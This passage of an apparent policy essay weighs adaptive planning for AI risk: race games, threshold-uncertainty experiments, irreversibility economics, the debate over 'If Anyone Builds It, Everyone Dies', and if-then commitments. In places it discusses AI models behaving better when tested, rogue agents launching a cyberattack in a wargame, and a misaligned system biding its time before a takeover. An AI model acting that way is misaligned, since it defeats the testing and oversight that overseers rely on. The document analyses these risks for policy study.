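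Not everyone agrees that a race is the bad outcome. The political scientist Sarah Kreps, in a paper collected in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that faster AGI development could make relations between the great powers more stable. If she is right, the payoff for mutual acceleration in the worked game would be higher, and if it rose above 3, the game would no longer be a dilemma.

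### Uncertain thresholds and broken pledges

In all these games, the size of the danger is known. With AI, people also disagree about how much capability is too much, and experiments on climate cooperation suggest that this kind of uncertainty alone can destroy cooperation.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, had 400 students in Germany play for real money in groups of ten. Each could buy up to ten poker chips at 10 cents and ten more at a euro, and put them in a common pot. Every chip in the pot earned each member 5 cents. If the pot fell short of a threshold, each member lost about 15 euros. Before buying, the players proposed a target and made pledges, which weren't binding.

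When the players knew that the threshold was 150 chips, 18 of 20 groups reached it. When they knew only that it lay between 100 and 200, 16 of 20 groups were certain to suffer the loss, and the other four had at least an 80 percent chance of suffering it. Uncertainty about the size of the loss, by contrast, made no significant difference.

The next question was how much uncertainty a group could tolerate. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, compared five ranges with the same midpoint, using ten groups for each:

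| Possible threshold, in chips | Groups that were certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Theory predicts a sharp change when the range of possible thresholds is about 16 chips wide. An expensive chip costs its buyer 95 cents after the 5 cents returned. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of w chips, each extra chip within that range reduces the chance of the 15-euro loss by 1/w, which is worth 15/w euros to the buyer. This covers the 95 cents only if w is below 15/0.95, or about 15.8. When the range is wider, the group would still gain by paying for complete safety, but each member does better by leaving the cost to the others.

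This is a problem for RDM, in which analysts widen ranges to avoid false confidence. Doing so is sensible when one agency pays for the precautions, but when rivals have to share the cost, a range wide enough to reflect the real uncertainty may lead each of them to do less. A range of 145 to 155 is within about 3 percent of its midpoint, while estimates of AI's doubling time alone differ by a factor of two.

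The players were students with a few euros at stake, not governments, and they played only one round that counted. They also knew that every value in the range was equally likely. Cooperation might be even harder without agreed odds. AI also rewards coming first, which the game did not. On the other hand, fewer countries matter in AI, and they can negotiate for years.

Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested whether a warning halfway through a game could rescue cooperation. Groups of six played ten rounds, and each player started with 40 dollars. If the group's contributions fell short of a threshold, the players lost 90 percent of what they had left. In three versions of the game, the threshold could at first lie anywhere from 0 to 240 dollars. After five rounds, some groups unexpectedly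 learned that the range was narrower.

| Information about the threshold | Average total contribution | Groups that gave at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| $120, known from the start | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 30% |
| Narrowed to $84–156 at half-time | $109 | 40% |
| Narrowed to $108–132 at half-time | $124 | 70% |

Only the precise warning raised contributions significantly in the second half. Even then, just 20 percent of the groups reached the 132 dollars (22 dollars per player) that would have made them completely safe. With ten groups in each row, the rise from 30 to 70 percent could be due to chance. A signpost can probably help rivals act together, but it has to be much more precise than one that a single planner uses to decide when to start preparing.

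### What a published trigger invites

A threat can secure cooperation only if everyone knows what triggers it. But companies can also learn from a published trigger what to avoid, what to lobby against and how long they have before it is met.

*Evasion.* In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. An AI developer that wanted a low score on a hacking test might not need to cheat. If the rule covers only the model, the company can move some of the hacking capability into software that customers run alongside it. The score then stays below the trigger while the danger grows. Officials' reliance on the signpost gives developers a reason to do this, which makes the signpost less reliable.

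When a government first announces a rule triggered by a test score of 50, few companies may know whether it will affect them. Once a company has a model that scores 49, it knows what the rule would cost. It can lobby against the rule by arguing that the test is out of date, that the margin of error is 5 points or that foreign rivals face no such rule, and all of this may be true. Politicians may then postpone the rule, as the EU did with its duties for high-risk systems.

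People who expect a restriction may rush to act before it takes effect. In 2003, the economists Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael found that landowners in North Carolina cut their trees earlier if the trees were close to colonies of an endangered woodpecker, because the law would have restricted logging once the bird moved in. Governments do this too. In August 1958, the United States announced that it would suspend nuclear testing at the end of October, and then carried out 37 tests in Nevada in the last seven weeks before the suspension.

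A trigger can leave too little time to respond if companies speed up once it goes off, even if the forecast behind it would have been correct without the plan. Suppose AI capability doubles every four months and the response takes 24 months. A trigger at 1/64 of the critical level should give just enough notice. But if companies then hurry to finish their models before the restrictions apply, and the doubling time falls to three months, capability reaches the critical level after 18 months. The response arrives six months late, when capability is at four times that level.

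Keeping the trigger secret would make it harder to evade, but then it couldn't deter anyone, and companies couldn't prepare to comply. A government can publish the trigger and the response but keep the test questions secret. It can also apply the rule to models that companies have already trained, which reduces the reward for finishing training early. The rule is harder to apply to models that anyone can already download. Inspections and several independent signposts would also help, though each gives lobbyists something more to dispute.

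### Rivals inside the simulation

The most direct fix is to let simulated rivals choose their moves after seeing the policy. The analyst then varies how the rival responds instead of which move it makes. Suppose the worked game lasts ten rounds, and later rounds count as much as earlier ones. The table shows a country's total payoff against three kinds of rival, with regret in brackets.

| Policy | Rival always accelerates | Rival restrains until the country accelerates | Rival always restrains | Largest regret |
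|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always accelerate | 10 (0) | 13 (17) | 40 (0) | 17 |
| Always restrain | 0 (10) | 30 (0) | 30 (10) | 10 |
| Restrain until the rival accelerates | 9 (1) | 30 (0) | 30 (10) | 10 |

Accelerating had no regret when the rival's moves were fixed, but it has the largest regret in the table when the rival can respond. The conditional policy is never worse than permanent restraint and does much better against a rival that always accelerates. The conditional policy's regret of 10 comes entirely from failing to exploit a rival that never retaliates. If officials agree that no such rival exists, the policy's largest regret is 1.

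Analysts can use such a simulation to find out which beliefs about the rival determine the choice and how much the results depend on monitoring. If the rival accelerates in secret and the country takes five rounds to notice, the conditional policy earns 5 against it instead of 9.

The analyst still has to decide how rivals might behave. Someone who thinks China will always accelerate can leave out the other two columns and get the same answer as before. A computer can search for the response that hurts a policy most, which might reveal loopholes nobody had considered. But no real rival may choose that response, because rivals pursue their own interests and don't simply want the plan to fail.

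### Estimating what the rival wants

Adversarial risk analysis deals with that last problem by modelling what the rival wants. The statisticians David Ríos Insua, Jesús Ríos and David Banks set it out in 2009. An analyst uses it to advise only one side, without assuming that the players know each other's payoffs. The analyst writes down the rival's decision problem and assigns probabilities to its possible goals and beliefs. Working out the rival's best reply to each policy under many sets of these goals and beliefs gives the probability of each reply.

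Suppose one country in the AGI race announces its choice first, with the same invented figures as before. If it accelerates, its rival always will too, but if it holds back, its rival will do the same only if it rates the danger above 16. If the analyst thinks the rival's rating is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 40, there is a 60 percent chance that the rival will respond to restraint with restraint.

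A country that puts the cost at 10 can then expect 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 34, or 49.6, from restraint and 50 from acceleration. The two options are almost equal, whereas the same country would clearly have accelerated if both had chosen at once. If the rival's figure could be as high as 60, the chance that it responds with restraint rises to 73 percent, and restraint is worth about 53.

So the method can show that a public commitment changes the right choice, and by roughly how much. But it requires probabilities for the rival's goals, and people who can't agree on a forecast are unlikely to agree on those. The analyst can instead look for the break-even point, as with the city's barrier and walls. Here, restraint is better if the chance that the rival reciprocates is above about 62 percent.

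The problem is harder if the rival is doing the same analysis. Its reply then depends on what it thinks the first country thinks, and so on without end. The analyst has to stop somewhere, and a rival that thinks one step further can take advantage.

### Partners who might leave

Researchers on water supply have studied a milder form of rivalry. Neighbouring utilities can save money by sharing water in a drought and building reservoirs together, but each can still act in its own interest. In *Power and Pathways*, Gold, Reed and colleagues examine the cooperative stability of such agreements, meaning whether any partner has a reason to deviate. They take an agreement that works well in many simulated futures, search for changes that would benefit one utility, and then examine how those changes would affect the others.

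Mutual restraint does poorly on this test in the worked game: a country that deviates gains 1, and its partner loses 3. An ordinary robustness test could miss this completely, because it would assume that both countries keep to the agreement in every future. The partner's loss is also useful to know, since it shows who depends on whom. A small utility may have no wish to leave an agreement but be very vulnerable if a large one does.

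A later paper by Gold, Reed and colleagues adds that an agreement must balance the partners' interests fairly. *Robust, Equitable and Stable Infrastructure Investment Pathways Require Cooperating Water Utilities* discusses the related problem of "counterparty risk", the danger that partners pose to each other. An agreement can reduce drought risk for the whole region and still leave one utility exposed to its neighbours' decisions.

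The same kind of study would be worth doing for an agreement between AI companies. An analyst could find out which company would gain most by leaving and how much its departure would hurt the others. This might reveal an easy way to strengthen the agreement, such as giving that company a larger share of some joint benefit.

The data for a similar model of AI companies would be much worse, however, because the companies have strong reasons not to reveal their plans to each other. Regional water utilities in North Carolina helped build a related study's model, which simulates their planning decisions to 2060, according to TACC's *cooperation rewards water utilities* (2022), an article from a computing centre in Texas. Water utilities also remain neighbours after a dispute, and none of them can gain a permanent lead by building a reservoir first.

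### Exercises with human players

Human players are useful because they can think of replies that no modeller has written down. RAND has used them in its "Day After AGI" exercises. Girven, who works on the exercises, reports 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. He describes their purpose as preparedness rather than prediction.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, in which players acted as senior American officials advising the president. In the first turn, they learned of a huge cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was behind it. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

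The players' choices depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they wanted an assertive response that would deter or forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If an AI system had acted on its own, they needed China's help to lock down networks quickly. They considered these responses incompatible. An adaptive plan triggered by "a major AI-enabled cyberattack" would therefore be incomplete, because the right response depends on who caused the attack.

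The players also looked for "no-regret" options, their term for steps that made sense whoever was guilty, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Accelerating also had no regret in the worked game, but it made the rival worse off and gave it a reason to accelerate too, whereas securing a power grid does much less to provoke a response.

Four runs of the game can show which questions officials are likely to ask and which tools they will wish they had, but not how often a given response would work. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and most of the others were analysts. Players with two hours and no real responsibility may also take risks that a cabinet member would not.

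The bigger limitation for studying strategic response is that all the players act for the United States. The organisers write the second turn in advance. In another scenario, Two Moonshots, China announces a 200-billion-dollar effort to reach AGI within twelve months, while an American company claims to have reached it already. The organisers also decide what China does in this scenario. They could give China its own team of players, let that team read the Americans' recommendations between turns, and see which parts of the plan it tries to get around.

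## When a step cannot be undone

If a rival finds a way around a rule, officials can normally rewrite the rule. Adaptive planning depends on corrections like this. Its fourth assumption is that people can correct errors at a cost they can bear, which fails when a step is irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo it or that undoing it would cost far more than taking it did.

### Four kinds of irreversibility

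Physical loss is the clearest kind of irreversible harm. If an AI agent disables a hospital's computers and patients die, those deaths are permanent even if technicians restore the computers.

Releasing an AI model can also be irreversible. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, a very large file of numbers, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers. About a week later somebody posted them online, and Meta could not recall the copies. Knowledge cannot be recalled either. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) treat research as irreversible because people who have learnt to build bombs will always know how.

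Economic dependence builds up more slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, give the example of secondary schools that adopt language models and may be unable to drop them even if it becomes clear that pupils learn less. A bank that replaces its junior analysts with an AI system could hire analysts again after a year, but after fifteen years it may have nobody left who can train them. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which people's ability to handle unfamiliar problems declines as they rely on AI, and can collapse past a threshold. In the model, users bear only part of that loss, so they adopt more AI than is best for society.

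Entrenched power is different because the step could be reversed, but those in charge don't want to reverse it. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials to obey them, and sometimes these people have refused. If AI systems did most of their work, a government could stay in power without their cooperation. The law might still require elections, but nobody would be able to enforce it.

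Signposts are most useful against dependence on AI, because it grows gradually and officials can measure it. For example, they could count the hospitals that can still work for a day without their AI systems. Signposts are less useful for the decision to publish a model, which has to be right beforehand because publishing takes only an afternoon.

### What it is worth to wait

Two papers from 1974 examined how cost-benefit analysis should treat irreversible steps. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considered the development of natural areas, and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. An analyst who replaces uncertain benefits with their averages will recommend irreversible steps too often, even to somebody who doesn't mind risk. The averages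 leave out the fact that a city that keeps a forest now can still cut it down next year, but can't bring it back after cutting it down.

In an invented example, a country can deploy an AI system that earns 10 in each of two periods. But with probability p, the system is dangerous and does harm of 100 in the second period instead of earning 10. The country can't withdraw the system after deploying it. If the country waits one period, it learns whether the system is dangerous.

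Deploying now is worth

10 + 10 × (1 − p) − 100 × p = 20 − 110p.

If the country waits, it earns nothing in the first period and deploys in the second only if the system is safe, which is worth

10 × (1 − p) = 10 − 10p.

A plain expected-value test compares deploying now with never deploying, which is worth 0. Deploying now passes this test if p is below 20/110, or about 0.18, but it is better than waiting only if p is below 0.10. If p is 0.15, deploying now is worth 3.5, so it passes the test, but waiting is worth 8.5.

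Economists use the term quasi-option value for the value of what people learn by waiting. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) calculates it as the value of waiting when you will learn something, minus the value of waiting when you won't. At p = 0.15, a country that waited and learned nothing would never deploy and would get 0, so the quasi-option value is 8.5. If the analyst subtracts this amount from the value of deploying now, that value falls from 3.5 to −5, and the plain test gives the right answer.

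At p = 0.05, waiting is worth 9.5 with learning and 4.5 without, so the quasi-option value is 5. Deploying now is worth 14.5, or 9.5 after subtracting the quasi-option value. That is still more than the 4.5 from waiting without learning, so the country should deploy now. Fisher and Hanemann argue that irreversibility lowers the value of a step, but that people should still take the step if its benefits are large enough.

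The case for waiting depends on how much the country learns. Suppose a period of testing detects a dangerous system with probability s. At p = 0.15, waiting is then worth 8.5 − 15 × (1 − s), which is better than deploying now only if the tests catch more than two thirds of dangerous systems. This is a serious limitation if AI models can recognise tests and behave better during them.

The example also shows how much reversibility is worth. If the country could deploy now, learn during the first period whether the system is dangerous, and withdraw a dangerous one before it did any harm, its expected value would be 10 + 8.5, or 18.5. That is 10 more than it expects from waiting, so it should be willing to give up as much as 10 for a form of deployment that it can end. For instance, a developer can switch off a model that customers use only on its servers, which it can't do once it has published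 the weights.

### A rival who does not wait

Now suppose a rival will deploy the same system regardless with probability 0.5, and any harm affects both countries. If the rival goes first, assume that it takes the whole market. A country that waited would then earn nothing but still face a 15 percent chance of losing 100. Waiting is now worth

0.5 × 8.5 + 0.5 × (−15) = −3.25.

Deploying is still worth 3.5 if two dangerous deployments do no more damage than one, so the country should deploy even though it has learned nothing new about the system's safety. Deploying becomes the better choice once the chance that the rival deploys exceeds about 21 percent.

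Officials who argue that somebody else will deploy anyway assume that a second deployment adds no harm. If each dangerous deployment causes its own damage of 100, deploying is worth −4 and waiting is again slightly better. A second published model that gives criminals the same instructions as the first may add very little harm, but a second fleet of unreliable agents running power grids could double the damage.

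The example also treats the rival's behaviour as fixed, whereas in the repeated game the rival could reward restraint with restraint. If waiting reduced the chance of the rival deploying from 50 to 20 percent, it would be worth 3.8 and narrowly the better choice.

### Caution can be irreversible too

Regulation also has costs that nobody can recover. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, uses the example of a coal power station that has to install scrubbers to clean its smoke. If the smoke turns out to be less harmful than people thought, the owner can't get the money back. This is a reason to wait before regulating, while the risk of permanent damage is a reason to regulate early.

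In AI, a government might pay for secured data centres that nobody turns out to need. A company might abandon a training run, or researchers might move abroad and stay there. If a pause delays a medical discovery by a year, some patients will die that year whom the discovery would have saved. A ban may also outlast its reasons because agencies and companies have adjusted to it.

A simple formula can combine both kinds of irreversibility. Suppose a government can buy a safeguard now or wait to find out whether the danger is real. If it waits and the danger is real, it suffers a permanent loss L before the safeguard is ready. If it buys now and there is no danger, it can recover some of the money but loses a sunk cost S. Buying now is better if

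p > S / (S + L).

With S = 10 and L = 100, the government should act if it thinks the chance of danger is above 9 percent. If the permanent loss L is only 10, it should wait unless the chance is above 50 percent. Renting the safeguard or passing a rule that expires would make S smaller, so the government could act earlier.

*Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) studied this tension for pollution that accumulates. People may want to emit less now in case the damage proves permanent, but also to invest less in pollution control in case the equipment proves useless. Pindyck reports that in an earlier model by Kolstad, faster learning lowered current emissions if regulation had no sunk costs, but could raise or lower them if some costs were sunk.

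In Pindyck's own model, uncertainty is a reason to delay. The harm done by each tonne of a pollutant varies unpredictably over the years, and the government can permanently end all emissions at a cost it cannot recover. Under an ordinary test, it should do so once the expected damage from further emissions exceeds that cost. Pindyck multiplies this threshold by a factor that increases with uncertainty. If the harm per tonne has no upward or downward trend and varies by about 20 percent a year, and the discount rate is 4 percent, the factor is 2, so the government should wait until the expected damage is twice the cost.

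This result comes partly from assuming that the policy can never be relaxed and that each tonne of pollution does the same damage however much there already is. The model has no threshold like the one in the lake model, so waiting can't push the system past a point of no return.

Expecting to learn more later can be a reason to do less now, even when the damage lasts. Ulph and Ulph, in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, added uncertainty, learning and irreversibility to an existing model of climate change. They found that, for most parameter values, governments should cut emissions less today if they expect to learn more about the damage later. This can happen because governments that get bad news can still make up for some of the delay with deeper cuts. The same might be true of schools' dependence on AI, but a developer that has published a dangerous model can't make up for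 it by publishing fewer models next year.

The case for precaution also depends on people's attitude to risk. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied a product that may turn out to be toxic. They found that expected scientific progress justifies more prevention today only if people's prudence (how strongly uncertainty makes them save for the future) is more than twice their risk aversion (how much they dislike risk). For the utility functions economists use most often, this condition holds only for people with fairly low risk aversion. Irreversibility alone therefore doesn't justify the general advice to be careful until we know more.

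### How fast society should adopt AI

Acemoglu and Lensman apply these ideas to the adoption of AI across an economy. Each sector in their model can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, in which case some of the sectors that adopted it can't go back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that there won't be one.

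In a numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume an initial probability of 20 percent that the technology is dangerous. If it is, the disaster comes after 20 years on average, half the sectors using the technology cannot stop using it, and the damage in these sectors is between one and five times their output. If no disaster happens, the probability that the technology is dangerous falls to about 8 percent after 20 years and 3 percent after 40. They find that society should adopt the technology slowly at first and then faster. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2 to 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8 percent.

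There are two reasons for the counterintuitive result that society should adopt a faster-growing technology more slowly. The damage grows with the technology's power, and when growth is fast, most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a delay of a few years sacrifices relatively little. The effect appears only after a while. Under Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, the first sectors should adopt the faster-growing technology sooner, after about 9 years rather than about 18 for the slower-growing one. The published version of their paper (2024) limits the claim to cases where the damage is large.

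The very late start also depends on the assumption that the new technology is initially no better than the old one, so little is lost by waiting in the early years. If the technology were 25 percent better from the start, the least risky sectors should adopt it immediately, although full adoption would still take about 34 years in the case with slower growth. These figures are better evidence for the direction of the effects than for their timing.

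The model also assumes that people learn at the same speed regardless of how many sectors use the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) shows how much this assumption matters. In Gans's model, people discover harm only through use. If 40 percent of the economy adopts a harmful technology, people have a 40 percent chance of discovering the harm by the next period.

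The table applies Gans's model, without discounting the future, to a technology that earns 10 per period if it is safe and loses 100 per period if it is harmful. It shows how much of the economy should adopt the technology in the first of two periods. The last column uses what Gans calls lab learning and assumes that the laboratory always discovers whether the technology is safe.

| Chance that the technology is harmful | Nobody learns anything | Use reveals harm and is reversible | Use reveals harm and is irreversible | The lab reveals harm and use is irreversible |
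|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 100% | 100% | 58% | 0% |
| 10% | 0% | 100% | 45% | 0% |
| 15% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

If everyone adopts the technology when the chance of harm is 10 percent, society expects to lose 1 in the first period. But it also learns whether the technology is harmful, and if it can then abandon a harmful one, it expects to gain 9 in the second period, which outweighs the loss. If adoption is irreversible, optimists become more careful, while moderate pessimists may adopt part of the technology to learn about it. There is no reason to experiment on the whole economy if laboratory tests can show whether the technology is harmful.

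The disagreement is therefore partly about where harm shows up. Laboratories can test whether a model gives instructions for making a poison. They are less useful for finding out what happens when every pupil in a country has an AI tutor, because teachers and examiners will change their behaviour too. Fisher and Hanemann drew this distinction in 1985. People find out whether there is oil under the seabed by drilling, but a biologist can study a rainforest plant without anyone clearing the forest.

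Fisher and Hanemann also ask how much development is needed to get the information, which can matter more than whether any is needed. Suppose the technology has a 10 percent chance of being harmful, and a trial in 5 percent of the economy has a 90 percent chance of revealing any harm. The trial is then worth about 7.5, even if those who took part can't go back. In Gans's version, where 5 percent adoption has only a 5 percent chance of revealing harm, the best policy is worth about 1.

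*The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024), an article for a wider audience, recommends small-scale experiments while people can still limit the damage, instead of a pause. Gans also wants governments to fund alternative AI designs that the market neglects. Without them, a regulator may discover that the dominant design is harmful but have nothing to replace it with, which is a form of economic dependence.

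His formal paper is mainly about job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity, and he associates catastrophic risk with future AGI rather than current systems. The case for learning by doing depends on people surviving to use what they learn.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both ways of learning. In the model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology in each period, and it can't scale back down. It learns both from scaling up and from the passage of time, and it may know more than the regulator. The company is keener to scale up than is good for society, because it gains more from success or suffers less from harm than society does.

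They recommend a cap on how far the company may scale up by each date. Using only its own information, the regulator sets the cap where it would stop if it ran the technology itself, and can raise the cap as it learns more. The cap prevents the company from going faster. If the company chooses to go slower, it has probably seen a danger or wants to wait for more information, and society benefits from this restraint too because the company is keener to scale up than society is. The regulator therefore does at least as well as it would by controlling the technology directly.

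This strong guarantee covers uncertainty about the company but not the regulator's own uncertainty about the technology. The regulator still needs a probability that the technology is harmful, and an understanding of what it will learn and when. Under deep uncertainty, people disagree about these things, so they would also disagree about the cap. The model also includes only one company. If a foreign rival has no cap, slower progress at home may have the same drawback as waiting did in the example above.

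### The argument from a single chance

The economists allow for disasters, but in their models somebody is always left to change the policy afterwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI think that with AI there may be nobody. Their argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is a direct challenge to adaptive planning, and its core goes roughly like this:

1. People can learn from a failure only if they survive it and can still correct the mistake.
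2. If an AI system that is able to take over the world has the wrong goals, nobody will be able to correct the mistake.
3. Weaker systems may not reveal how such a system would behave.
4. Therefore people can't rely on trial and error to make the first such system safe.

The conclusion is weaker than the claim in the book's title. To show that everyone would die, Yudkowsky and Soares also need to show that every other way of making the system safe would fail.

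### Learning without a disaster

The first premise is nearly true by definition, but people can learn about a system without waiting for all of it to fail. Engineers test parts until they break, run simulations and study accidents in similar machines. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* criticizes the book for describing accidents with nuclear reactors and spacecraft but not the reactors that worked and the craft that returned safely. Apollo 11 landed people on the Moon on the first attempt, after earlier missions had tested nearly every other stage of the journey.

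This shows that a first attempt can succeed, but NASA had advantages that AI developers lack. Its engineers knew the laws that governed the flight and could calculate what would happen in places where no one had been. There is no comparable theory of what goals an AI system will have after training. An AI system may also behave differently in tests than in real use, a problem NASA did not have with the Moon.

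### Whether one failure would be final

A December 2025 review of the book in Lawfare considers its thesis unproven and lists three open questions. One is whether a misaligned AI system, meaning one whose goals conflict with its developers' goals, would succeed in overthrowing humanity. The second premise covers this by definition, because it is about systems that are able to overthrow humanity, so the doubt is whether anyone will build such a system before people have good defences. If several companies have systems of similar strength, the others might help to stop one that went wrong. But companies copy each other's training methods, so their systems might also go wrong in the same way.

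Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money as the last, but the top rung explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung that is. The non-review replies that experience with AI so far doesn't suggest any such single threshold.

How reassuring that experience is depends on where an explosive rung could be. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the ladder is harmless, and otherwise the explosive rung is equally likely to be any of the first 20. The first step has a 2.5 percent chance of killing everyone. After ten safe steps, the chance that the ladder has an explosive rung has fallen from 50 to 33 percent, but the risk of the next step has risen to 3.3 percent, because the explosive rung, if it exists, must be one of the next ten.

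Acemoglu and Lensman, by contrast, assume that if their technology is dangerous, disaster is equally likely every year, so a decade without one makes the next year look safer. Both assumptions fit an uneventful past equally well. Safe experience should reassure people who think the danger depends on time or ordinary use. People who think it depends on reaching a certain level of capability should become more optimistic about the full range of levels but more worried about the next one.

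### What weaker systems can teach

Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. In a passage cited in the discussion of *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accuses Yudkowsky of confusing two claims: that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, and that they can't learn anything from experiments and failures before then. Christiano rejects the second claim and expects developers to learn a lot from ordinary research, with plenty of trial and error.

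OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment, or learning from each release how to make the next one safe, relies on the same idea. One commenter on the non-review argues that there is still a gap between the time when people can observe their failures and the time when "failure kills the observer". Even if progress is gradual, lessons from the first period must still apply in the second. A small increase in capability could turn a failed takeover attempt into a successful one, much as a small increase in reliability can make a long cyberattack work.

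Developers can at least test how well lessons transfer between the systems they have. Before training a new model, they could write down how well they expect each safety method to work on it, and then check. Being right for five models in a row would be good evidence that they understood their methods. If they were often wrong, they would have little reason to trust those methods on a much stronger system. Even a perfect record would come only from models that couldn't take over, so it wouldn't prove that the methods would work on one that could. But it would be much more useful than a record of harmless releases.

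Such tests would also partly answer Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticises the book's evidence. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* points out that the book's basic story dates mostly from 2005 to 2008, long before anyone could study modern AI systems, and that many researchers who worry about AI have since come to disagree with it. An old argument can still be right, but people can now test parts of this one on real systems.

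Near-misses could teach people more than routine use. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defence of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that people might learn something useful if a weaker AI system tried to take over and failed. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was a near-miss in a looser sense, because it did real damage but people could still investigate and respond.

Whether a failed takeover attempt comes before a successful one depends on how cautious the AI systems are. If a system makes an attempt as soon as it has a 10 percent chance of success, the first attempt will fail nine times out of ten, and people will have a warning. If it waits until its chance is 90 percent, the first attempt will succeed nine times out of ten. A patient system may therefore behave well until it is too late to stop it. Developers who remove reckless behaviour from their models without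 changing the underlying goals could make things worse, because they might also remove the warning.

The world may also change before a decisive system arrives. *I enjoyed most of IABIED* praises the book's explanation of the risk but says it leaves crucial counterarguments unanswered. The blogger Zvi, in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, traces the reviewer's doubts to an expectation that the world will have changed in important ways by the time such a system arrives. For example, weaker AI systems might help people find flaws in stronger ones. That would make the third premise less worrying, if people can trust the weaker systems.

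### How likely the danger has to be

People can reject the claim in the book's title and still think its argument justifies great caution. *A Reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* answers the philosopher William MacAskill's criticism of the book. It argues that nobody should be more than 90 percent confident that all the claims needed for a race to superintelligence to be safe are true, which leaves at least a 10 percent chance of ruin. A comment in the discussion, apparently by MacAskill, objects that the book makes a much stronger claim than a 10 percent risk.

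That is a fair criticism of the book, but a planner may not need the stronger claim. In the worked example, deploying immediately was better than waiting only if p was below one period's earnings divided by the harm, which was 10/100, or 10 percent. If the harm is a thousand times one period's earnings, the limit is 0.1 percent. People who put the risk of ruin at 2 percent and people who put it at 90 percent should then both prefer to wait.

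This holds only if waiting reveals the danger, so the third premise also weakens the case for delay. If weaker systems reveal nothing about stronger ones, a country that spends the extra time studying weaker systems won't learn whether the stronger ones are dangerous. The delay would have to produce some other kind of knowledge, such as a theory of how training shapes an AI system's goals. Without it, the country would face the same choice as before, and could avoid the gamble only by never building the system.

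## Deciding responses in advance and keeping to them

When a mistake would be permanent, a late response does little good. Some of the lead time goes into arguing about what to do, and people can do that before the danger appears. If AI capability doubles every four months, officials who need a new EU law have to start work on it when capability is at about 1/1,450 of the critical level. If the law has already been passed and only six months of testing and installing safeguards remain, the trigger can be set at 35 percent of the critical level.

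Preparing a response saves a lot of time if the people responsible still carry it out when the trigger occurs, which may be years after they agreed to it.

### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated measure once somebody observes a stated AI capability or risk. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Holden Karnofsky (2024) gives the example of a model that can talk a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. He helped to develop such commitments in 2023, later led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, and is married to the company's president, so he isn't a neutral judge of how well they work.

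In his example, a developer whose model has this ability may offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting the advice. It must also store the model's weights where terrorists are very unlikely to get them. A developer that can't do both must not deploy the model or even keep it. In practice, it would probably have to stop developing more capable models once tests showed they were getting close to this ability.

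People who disagree about how fast AI will advance can still accept a promise to add safeguards if tests show that AI has a particular ability. Those who expect the ability next year expect the safeguards then too, while those who think it will never come expect to pay only for the tests.

Developers cannot easily tell whether a model could help a novice make a chemical or biological weapon. In the ideal experiment, researchers would give some novices the model and others only search engines and textbooks, then count how many in each group made a working weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so Karnofsky lists substitutes. Volunteers could do similar laboratory work with a harmless organism. A human expert could play the part of a future model by chat, which would show where advice helps most. The usual approach is to ask the model questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does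 badly is probably a poor adviser, but developers learn little from a good result, because answering questions is easier than guiding a novice through laboratory work.

Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show the risk was high either. It supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available before they end.

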